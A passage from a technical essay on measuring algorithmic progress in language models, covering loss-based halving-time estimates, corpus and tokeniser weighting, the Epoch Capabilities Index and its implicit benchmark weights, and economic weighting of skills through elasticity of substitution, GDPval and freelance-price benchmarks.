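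The formula for the weights applies to any groups of tokens with different slopes, even if skills aren't discrete. Other work supports the more general point that a smooth total can hide uneven progress. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues from the same year, in which splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs hidden by the average.

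### The eight-month halving time

The best-known rate of algorithmic progress for language models is based on loss. In 2024, Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models released between 2012 and 2023, of which they could use 231. The results came from three standard tests of next-word prediction: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. They fitted an equation of the form

L = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

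in which the effective amounts equal the real ones multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year. That growth is the algorithmic progress, and the fit finds the rate that best explains why newer models reach lower losses than their size and data alone would predict.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7× a year. From 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, though no pair of models in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

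Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation. A version with separate exponents for each test predicted held-out results very slightly better than the one they chose. The data were therefore compatible with a single index but didn't require one, and they preferred the simpler version partly because it gives one rate of progress instead of a different rate for each test.

They also tried a more direct method, tracking the least compute that models needed to match the loss of a particular older model. That compute halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's loss (a 4.1× reduction per year), every 6.9 months for Gopher's (3.3×) and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's (1.7×). GPT-2 and Megatron-LM have similar losses, so most of the gap between their rates is probably noise from the small number of models.

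### Later criticism

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the result badly, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes gains from methods to data and underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the fit overestimates progress.

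Whitfill tested this on simulated losses, using the real dataset sizes and dates. The true rate was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when method quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress in using data by dividing the yearly improvement by β, so as a first pass, substituting the higher value makes that rate about nine times slower. Applying the same correction to their headline halving time would lengthen it from eight months to six years. Whitfill warned that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One, suggested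 by Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart. The full ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons, where the slowest halving time was 15 months.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called the criticism potentially devastating. He kept the central estimate of about 3× a year, but recalculating with updated data widened the interval from roughly 1.8× to 6.3× in the original paper to 1.5× to 64×. Whitfill had also found a bug in the code, which made little difference. Part of the measured rate may come from growth in scale instead of new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues argued. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* therefore dismisses the eight-month figure as mostly an artefact.

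The weights are a separate issue from these criticisms. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 use the same test articles from Wikipedia. Penn Treebank consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, with uncommon words replaced by a placeholder. Coding therefore has almost no weight in the eight-month figure. Factual recall has some, since predicting an encyclopaedia takes knowledge, but Penn Treebank's placeholder removes many of the rare names that would test it. Even if the statistics were perfect, the figure would measure the rate of progress in predicting encyclopaedia and newspaper prose.

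### How the corpus sets the weights

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, measured loss separately on 546 domains of English text and code, such as individual internet forums and programming languages. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each domain. Ordinary perplexity weights each domain by the number of tokens they sampled from it. Most training corpora consist mainly of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but most of the domains in *Paloma* come from elsewhere. A model trained only on Common Crawl does worse on this mix than it would on one like its training data.

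They also calculated a macro average, which weights each domain equally. Equal weights are no more neutral than weights based on token frequency, because someone still decides where one domain stops and the next begins. If code is split into 100 programming languages, it counts as 100 domains instead of one. The result also depends on whether losses are averaged before or after they are converted to perplexity. The macro average uses perplexities, and one of their models had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection's scientific papers, which contained a lot of typesetting code. If the other six domains in that collection each had a perplexity of 14, the plain average of the seven would be about 56,000, while averaging the losses first and then converting to perplexity would give about 60.

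The same kind of model can score very differently on datasets that seem to cover the same subject. Magnusson and colleagues found a perplexity of only 14 on an overlapping set of academic papers that another team had processed differently. They warn against assuming that a model with a better fit to a domain has more of the skills its writers value. Much of any loss also comes from ordinary words because they occur so often. About 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss.

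The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, also affects the weights. On a fixed text, splitting code more finely raises coding's share of the tokens but usually lowers the loss on each one, so the two changes roughly cancel in the total. They don't cancel if researchers take a fixed number of tokens from each domain. If they sample 100,000 tokens of prose at four characters per token and 100,000 tokens of code at two, code makes up a third of the characters. With a tokeniser that averages four characters per token on both, code would make up half.

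Changing the tokeniser between the old and new methods causes a different error, because the two losses are averages over different units. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text instead of tokens partly fixes this. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching from whole words to word pieces cut a model's perplexity by about 30% with no other change. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the switch alone would look like more than three years of progress. They found a halving time of 8.0 months after allowing for vocabulary size, which suggests the problem is not serious in their data.

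Training data can have an equally large effect. In one cited experiment, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training mix, without increasing the total amount of data, lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Presumably the gain comes partly from a better model and partly from training on text that resembles the test.

### Equal loss and equal skill

The weights would not matter if models with equal loss always had equal skills. At any given amount of compute, the same multiplier would then apply to every skill.

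Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, came close to finding this, provided that the training data stay the same. They used more than 6,000 saved versions of language models, including both transformers and Mamba models, which process text through a running memory. For each training set-up they plotted loss on general text against loss on nine tests, mostly of common sense and general knowledge. The points followed a regular curve:

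test loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the losses that no amount of training on that data would remove, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, while changing the architecture or the tokeniser hardly shifted it, and model size and the training algorithm's settings made little or no difference. So two models trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on the tests.

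This supports using loss to measure progress in architecture, with some reservations. The main results are for the average over the nine tests, which could hide differences that offset each other, and none of the nine tests coding. The models the team trained were small, with around 420 million parameters. The team also measured test performance by the loss on the correct answer, which can improve without the model getting more questions right. On one set of difficult science questions, Mamba never did better than guessing, yet its loss followed the curve.

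*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) examines the effect of data more closely, with six training datasets and 11 downstream tasks. It finds that researchers can predict a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another. But they need a separate curve for each dataset, and a single loss value isn't enough to determine the curve.

The results in *Paloma* point the other way. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of 1 billion parameters each, identical except for the training corpus, and ranked them by perplexity on 16 sources of text and by score on eight downstream tests. No source had perplexity rankings that matched the score rankings on every test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the rank correlation between perplexity and score was −0.77 for C4, a collection of web pages, but 0.83 for WikiText. Since lower perplexity means better prediction, the models that were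 better at predicting WikiText tended to do worse on HellaSwag. These correlations are fragile because they come from only six models. The models' rankings on the same test also changed from one checkpoint to the next, with an average correlation of only 0.51, and Magnusson and colleagues advise against reading much into the results.

The two studies are broadly consistent, because the six models differ only in their training data, the one change that shifted the curve in the larger study. Loss therefore seems to measure gains from architecture reasonably well but gains from data poorly. If Ho is right that much of the recent gain came from better data, rates of progress estimated from loss are less reliable.

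*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly suggests that better data mainly improves benchmark results and practical uses, and probably not perplexity. Its example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about 1/600 of the training cost. The essay attributes a factor of 8 of this reduction to better data, though that figure is a guess. Loss on general text might show little of this improvement.

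Some architectures are exceptions too. Some models with a running memory can match a transformer's overall loss and still be worse at looking up details from earlier in a text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences, by extending Michaud and colleagues' model to architectures that differ in which tasks they can represent. If a new architecture makes a few tasks learnable that weren't before, the gain is concentrated in those tasks, but the loss averages it over every token.

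### After pretraining

Post-training further weakens the link between loss and skill. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, work through problems and give good answers, which are different tasks from predicting the next token on a web page. Suppose a new post-training method has a multiplier of 10 in coding and doesn't change how well the model predicts ordinary text. The multiplier calculated from loss is then exactly 1. If the method makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, that multiplier is below 1, which indicates regress even though coding has improved.

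Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out post-training, so their rate covers only the first stage of training. This omission has since become more important. Summarizing the evidence, Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks, as much as two years of progress at the loss-based rate. Ho guesses that the rate for all stages of training is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He doesn't think any existing estimate fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

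## Letting benchmark data set the weights: latent-factor and item-response models

Benchmark scores reflect the gains from post-training that loss doesn't measure, but a list of benchmarks has no built-in weights like the token counts of a text. A latent capability score gets its weights from the data. It is one number per model, chosen to best explain the model's scores on many benchmarks, and is called "latent" because it can't be observed directly.

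The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of statistical models that connect a trait nobody can observe, such as knowledge or stress, to the answers people give. In AI, language models take the place of students and benchmarks the place of exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a prominent score of this kind and covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it.

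### One scale for models and benchmarks

The ECI grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues gave each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes: WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles.

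| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The paper's data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairs are missing. The method can still compare models that have no benchmark in common. If one model has scores on an easy test and a medium one, and another has scores on the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects them. To get enough overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer. The fit then takes three steps:

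1. Start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
2. Adjust them all together until the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores is as small as possible, with a small penalty for large values.
3. Fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

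On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures.

Like a multilateral price index, the fit has no chain drift. However, a model's score may shift slightly when new results for other models are added, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

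### The weights inside the score

Nobody enters a weight for any benchmark, but the least-squares fit implies one. Hold the difficulties and slopes fixed, and let p_b be a model's predicted score on benchmark b. As the model's capability rises, this prediction rises at the rate

w_b = α_b × p_b × (1 − p_b)

At the best-fitting capability, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, each multiplied by w_b, add up to zero (ignoring the small penalty). If the actual score on one benchmark then goes up by a small amount δ, the capability has to rise by about

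δ × w_b ÷ Σ w²

to restore the balance, where the sum runs over all the benchmarks the model has taken. So a score point on benchmark b counts in proportion to w_b. With equal slopes, w_b is 0.25 for a test on which the model should get 50%, 0.09 for one at 90% and 0.0099 for one at 99%. The ratio is about 25 : 9 : 1.

The weights therefore depend on how capable a model is. For a model at ECI 145, a point on ARC-AGI counts 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML, because ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times as steep. A model at ECI 165 should have nearly solved ARC-AGI, and for that model a point on WeirdML counts 3.4 times as much as one on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it gains the 20 points between these two models in less than a year and a half.

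Tests of very different difficulty can also have nearly the same weight. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. If the predicted scores are close to these and the slopes are equal, the two tests count almost equally, because both scores are about 30 points from 50%.

An index of algorithmic progress has to combine compute multipliers, so we need to know how the fit treats those. Suppose that capability rises by a fixed amount whenever compute doubles, and that a new method has a multiplier of m_b in the skill that benchmark b tests. The score on b then goes up in proportion to w_b × log m_b. The fit multiplies this rise by w_b again, which gives an overall multiplier M of roughly

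log M ≈ (Σ w_b² × log m_b) ÷ (Σ w_b²)

This is a weighted geometric mean, like the multiplier from loss. The table applies it to year 1 of the running example, using one coding test and one recall test with equal slopes.

| Predicted coding score | Predicted recall score | M for year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.4 |

The formula is only approximate for gains this large. But a test on which models score 50% has almost eight times the weight of one on which they score 90%, so the index mostly reflects gains on the first test.

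Epoch AI has since replaced least squares in the general ECI with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The model allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes that scores near 0% and 100% contain less noise than those in the middle. This changes the weights considerably, and noisier benchmarks now count less. For benchmarks with the same slope and noise, and actual scores close to the predictions, the ratios are as follows.

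| | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score point, least squares | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| One score point, Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A given compute multiplier, least squares | 640 | 83 | 1 |
| A given compute multiplier, Bayesian | 25 | 9 | 1 |

Nearly solved tests still have little influence on the measured gain, but much more than they had before.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and did about as well in cross-validation, which checks predictions on data left out of the fit. With straight lines of equal slope, tests on which the model scores 50%, 90% and 99% all have the same weight, and a test it has fully solved has none. So two curves that fit the scores about equally well can imply very different weights, and we can't determine from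 the data which weights are right.

### Splitting a benchmark in two

The weights also depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used the average score on each benchmark because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would therefore give the same questions about twice the weight.

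The fit adds up one squared gap per benchmark, so splitting a test in half makes it contribute two gaps instead of one. A basket with one coding test and one recall test, both at 50% and with equal slopes, gives a multiplier of 4.5 for year 1. Splitting the coding test in two raises this to 5.8. Splitting it into ten, one for each of ten programming languages, raises it to 8.6, even though no model has answered any new questions. The Bayesian version has much the same problem because it treats each benchmark's noise as independent, and so counts the ten scores as ten separate pieces of evidence.

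Item response theory rules this out only if the model fits exactly. In that case it has a property called invariance, which the glossary from Stata, a maker of statistical software, defines to mean that a person's estimated trait should be the same whichever questions the estimate uses. For AI, an exact fit would mean that one capability explained every score. Coding and recall would then have the same multiplier, so the choice of weights would make no difference and the index wouldn't need them.

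Ho and colleagues recommend fitting the model to individual questions. How the questions are grouped would then no longer matter, but the number of questions would matter more. MMLU, a broad exam with about 16,000 questions, could far outweigh a benchmark with a few hundred difficult tasks unless someone decided how many questions to include for each skill.

The overall trend seems robust to small changes in the basket. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in the main fit. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with benchmarks dropped at random, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also found that models' capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading laboratories report results than on the others. This difference is about a fifth of a year's progress and was not statistically significant. Random omissions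 leave the mix of subjects roughly unchanged, though, so the first test can't show whether the trend would hold for a basket that emphasised different skills. Ho and colleagues think their basket probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Three of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself were mathematics tests, and of all 38 benchmarks, TriviaQA comes closest to a pure test of factual recall.

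### From a capability score to a yearly rate

To get a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues combined the capability scores with estimates of training compute, F, using the equation

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, and b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so better methods can't account for their differences in capability. The average k was 0.168.

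With k fixed, b is the part of a model's capability that its compute doesn't explain. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute alone would produce the same gain if log compute rose by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. Algorithmic progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^1.77, or roughly 6, each year.

Each family on its own gives a different answer.

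| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |

A lower k raises the rate in two ways. It attributes less of the growth in capability to compute, which leaves more for b, and it also makes any given rise in b worth more compute. If capability rises by r a year and log compute by g, the yearly multiplier is

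exp((r − k × g) ÷ k) = exp(r ÷ k − g)

All three rows are consistent with r of about 0.62 and g of about 1.8, or roughly sixfold growth in compute each year, so nearly all of the spread from 4 to 20 comes from k. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure because it was far above earlier estimates, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried several other methods, some of which include distilled models. These models learn partly from a larger model's outputs, so they benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own training figures.

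| Method | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6 |
| Following models with the highest b instead of the highest capability | 9 |
| Including distilled models | 5 |
| Estimating k from all models with known compute | 2.7 |
| Fitting compute and release date in one regression | 20 |
| Comparing models of similar capability directly (median) | 10 |

The 2.7 is probably too low. Larger models tend to be newer, so a line through all of them counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute, which makes k too high. The regression cannot reliably separate the effect of compute from that of time, because the two rose together.

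For the direct comparison, Ho and colleagues used ten overlapping ranges of capability. They tracked how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each range fell, much as MIRI's post did with its thresholds.

The ten yearly multipliers were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. Their harmonic mean is 5.5, their geometric mean 15 and their arithmetic mean 79. Ho and colleagues consider this method unreliable. They give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in one month annualises to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million.

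A less obvious problem is that the main estimate probably divides a gain in one mixture of skills by a slope measured on another. The LLaMA models date from 2023 and 2024, and the fit gives most weight to the tests they had partly solved, probably older exams and common-sense questions. For the frontier models of 2025, more of the weight falls on hard mathematics and coding. The mismatch would be fine if a single capability lay behind both mixtures.

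### One dimension or several

Burnell and colleagues tested that assumption before the ECI existed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), they analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. The factors also related differently to model size, which is a reason to expect their compute multipliers to differ.

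A 2024 study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which Ho and colleagues cite as a forerunner, used principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores, and within some model families the components rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

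Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied the same technique in 2025 to nearly the same data as the Rosetta Stone paper. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to their capability score. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

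The one-number fit's errors follow a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the developers have different priorities. The fit was still good on most benchmarks with plenty of data. On those with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation.

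Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for software engineering (SWE), mathematics and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the SWE and mathematics scores keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then refit the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in that domain. The refit uses least squares, so the 25 : 9 : 1 rule still applies. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere.

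In September 2026, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the score of OpenAI's new flagship.

| | General ECI | Math ECI | SWE ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

Astra's Math ECI was a record. Each of the two models beats the other in at least one domain, which suggests unequal multipliers. A three-point gap could be noise, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models are often three to five points wide and domain scores are based on fewer benchmarks. Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software is harder to explain as noise.

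The six points can be roughly converted into training compute. GPT-5 is 0.84 units ahead of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Rosetta Stone paper, and 20 points ahead on the ECI. Six points are therefore about 0.25 units, which would take 4.5 times the training compute at the paper's k of 0.168. So relative to the usual balance between the two skills, Astra's effective compute is several times higher in mathematics than in software engineering. The 4.5 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the conversion assumes that k hasn't changed since 2025.

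The domain scores can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering, which is the question that matters most for an index of progress. Epoch AI warns that the domain scores all rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. This happens because the test difficulties are fixed. If mathematics improves three times as fast as everything else, models pass from 20% to 80% on each mathematics test within a small range of general capability, so the fit gives those tests steep slopes. A large gain in mathematics then adds no more ECI points than an ordinary gain in another domain. In the running example, if coding efficiency always doubled three times for every doubling in recall, a Coding ECI and a Recall ECI would rise at the same pace.

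A fuller solution is to give each model several capabilities, say four, and let each benchmark depend on a different mixture of them. Including people as test-takers makes the need for more than one scale obvious. Most adults can solve visual puzzles that language models long failed to solve, yet would do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. A single ranking cannot place them above the models on one test and below them on the other.

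With several axes, though, the scores alone don't determine what the axes are. One analyst might describe each model by its coding and its recall, and another by their average and difference, and both descriptions would predict the same scores. Choosing between them requires assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as other people at everything, or that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. These assumptions have a large influence when most of the scores are missing. Anyone who wants a single rate of progress also still has to weight the four axes.

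### What models share and what people need

The best argument for a single capability score is that it predicts results it was not fitted to. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes at a given success rate. They fitted a line relating the capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the rest. The R², or share of variation explained, was 0.85. Using scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

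An average over many noisy tests can evidently predict performance on METR's tasks better than one noisy coding test, even though those tasks are mostly about software. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the mean. The math benchmark FrontierMath reached an R² of 0.97, though with only about ten models.

This correlation is good evidence that the score measures something real, but it doesn't show that one multiplier fits every skill. Newer and larger models have both higher capability scores and longer time horizons, so the two would be correlated even if multipliers differed between skills. A stricter test would check whether models with the same capability score also have the same time horizon.

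The weights also reflect what the benchmarks have in common, which can differ from what matters to users. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it gives "more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal", meaning the most information about the shared capability. Suppose nine benchmarks in a basket are exams and the tenth measures whether a model can work for a day without making a serious mistake. If that reliability is unrelated to exam results, the tenth benchmark's fitted slope will be near zero and it will get almost no weight, even though a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised might care about little else. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

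In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. This is consistent with the index, which doesn't define a score at which a model is good enough to employ, but it means that a high rank is weak evidence of usefulness for a particular job.

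The general capability that the model estimates also depends on which benchmarks are included. If someone added twenty reliability tests to the nine exams, the estimate would mostly reflect reliability, and the exam results would become the exception. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. This policy is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to judgement and depends on what other people have built. The general ECI, for example, contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a breakthrough in that field would barely affect it unless it also improved other skills. To produce a Cyber ECI, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks and refit the whole model.

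Even within one basket, different models have scores on different benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores to enter the ECI, and developers tend to report favorable results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. But if most of a model's few scores come from coding tests, its "general" capability score mostly measures coding, and comparing it with a model tested mainly on mathematics compares two different skills.

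A forecaster who doesn't know which tasks future models will face has good reason to use the shared component anyway, since it is probably the best single guide to an untested skill. Someone with a particular use in mind would do better with a different set of benchmarks. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's developers said they planned to let users who disagreed with Epoch AI's selection choose their own subset of benchmarks.

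## Weighting skills by economic value or by use

Users who choose their own benchmarks still have to decide how much weight to give each one, based on what they want the index for. In year 1 of the running example, coding gains 10× and recall gains 2×. A software firm might put 0.9 of the weight on coding, which gives a weighted geometric mean of 8.5×. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot factual questions might put 0.9 on recall, which gives 2.3×.

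Neither figure would suit an AI laboratory that is automating its own research, because one step that AI can't do may hold up all the others. A regulator worried about one hazard, such as help with making a pathogen, needs the multiplier for that skill alone, since a rarely used skill barely affects a usage-weighted average.

At its release in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5. According to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Opus led Fable by more than 100 Elo points on a test of professional tasks, equivalent to winning about 64% of direct comparisons, but its factual knowledge was worse. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the weight given to factual knowledge.

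### Cost shares and small gains

Economists' standard rule is to weight an industry's productivity gains by its sales as a share of GDP. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain times that share. If steel sales equal 2% of GDP, a 1% productivity gain in steel raises output by 0.02%. The weights can add up to more than 1 because they include sales between industries, which don't count towards GDP.

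For a laboratory, the corresponding weights are each skill's share of its compute. If half its compute goes to coding, a 1% saving in the compute used for coding frees 0.5% of the total. If the laboratory has allocated its compute optimally, an extra unit is equally valuable for every skill, so the weights don't require a separate estimate of how valuable coding is.

The rule works for small gains because they barely change the shares. In 2019 David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to large gains, where the result depends on how readily people replace one kind of work with another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose the compute needed for a unit of coding falls by 1% relative to recall. At σ = 1, the laboratory does 1% more coding relative to recall, and its shares of compute stay the same. Below 1, the two kinds of work are complements,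 and coding's share shrinks as coding needs less compute. At σ = 0, the laboratory does both kinds of work in fixed proportions, however much compute each needs.

The table shows the total gain for a laboratory that starts with half its compute on each skill, if only coding improves.

| Coding multiplier | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
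| 1,000 | 32 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 4 | 2 |

Hulten's rule is right in every column for the 1% gain, but the three answers differ by a factor of 16 for the thousandfold gain. When skills are complements, the total gain has a ceiling that depends on the skill that hasn't improved.

Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil accounted for a small share of spending, but it was hard to replace. They also estimated that bottlenecks in slow-growing industries had reduced total growth over the postwar period by 20 percentage points.

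If σ is the same at every scale, the general formula is

M = (Σ w_s × m_s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

where w_s is a skill's share of compute under the old method. This gives the harmonic mean when σ is 0, the geometric mean as σ approaches 1, and the arithmetic mean when σ is 2. Choosing one of these means therefore amounts to an assumption about how far people will shift towards whatever has become cheap.

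### A bottleneck in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of complements. GDPval is OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, such as preparing a price quote or an investigator's report. On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do a task in the public set, and GPT-5 was 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's work, and GPT-5's version beat the professional's only 39% of the time.

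Suppose a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The speed-up is then

404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

The 4.5 minutes of model time make up about 1% of the total, so even an instant model would raise the speed-up only to 1.14. The fastest model in the comparison did worst overall.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up with review and redoing |
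|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

These models are old, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the calculation understates the speedup in some ways. For example, people get quicker at checking and can often fix a draft without starting again. But if review still took 109 minutes, even a perfect, instant model would speed up the work only 3.7-fold.

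### Weights from paid work

Economic weights could come from national accounts, which is where GDPval starts. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the occupations in each with the highest total wages, generally five per sector. They required at least 60% of an occupation's tasks to be digital, according to O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, five of which are public.

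GDP and wages determine which occupations are in the basket but don't affect the weights. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, and every task counts equally. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. The values in the public set range from $13 to $4,114. Models won most often on the shortest tasks, which tend to be worth least, so weighting by dollar value would probably lower their scores.

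*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices of 240 finished projects. The team bought most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, along with the clients' briefs. The projects originally cost $143,991 in total. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version in place of the freelancer's. The results at launch can be calculated by counting each project equally or by weighting each one by its price.

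| Agent | Share of projects completed | Share of total price |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
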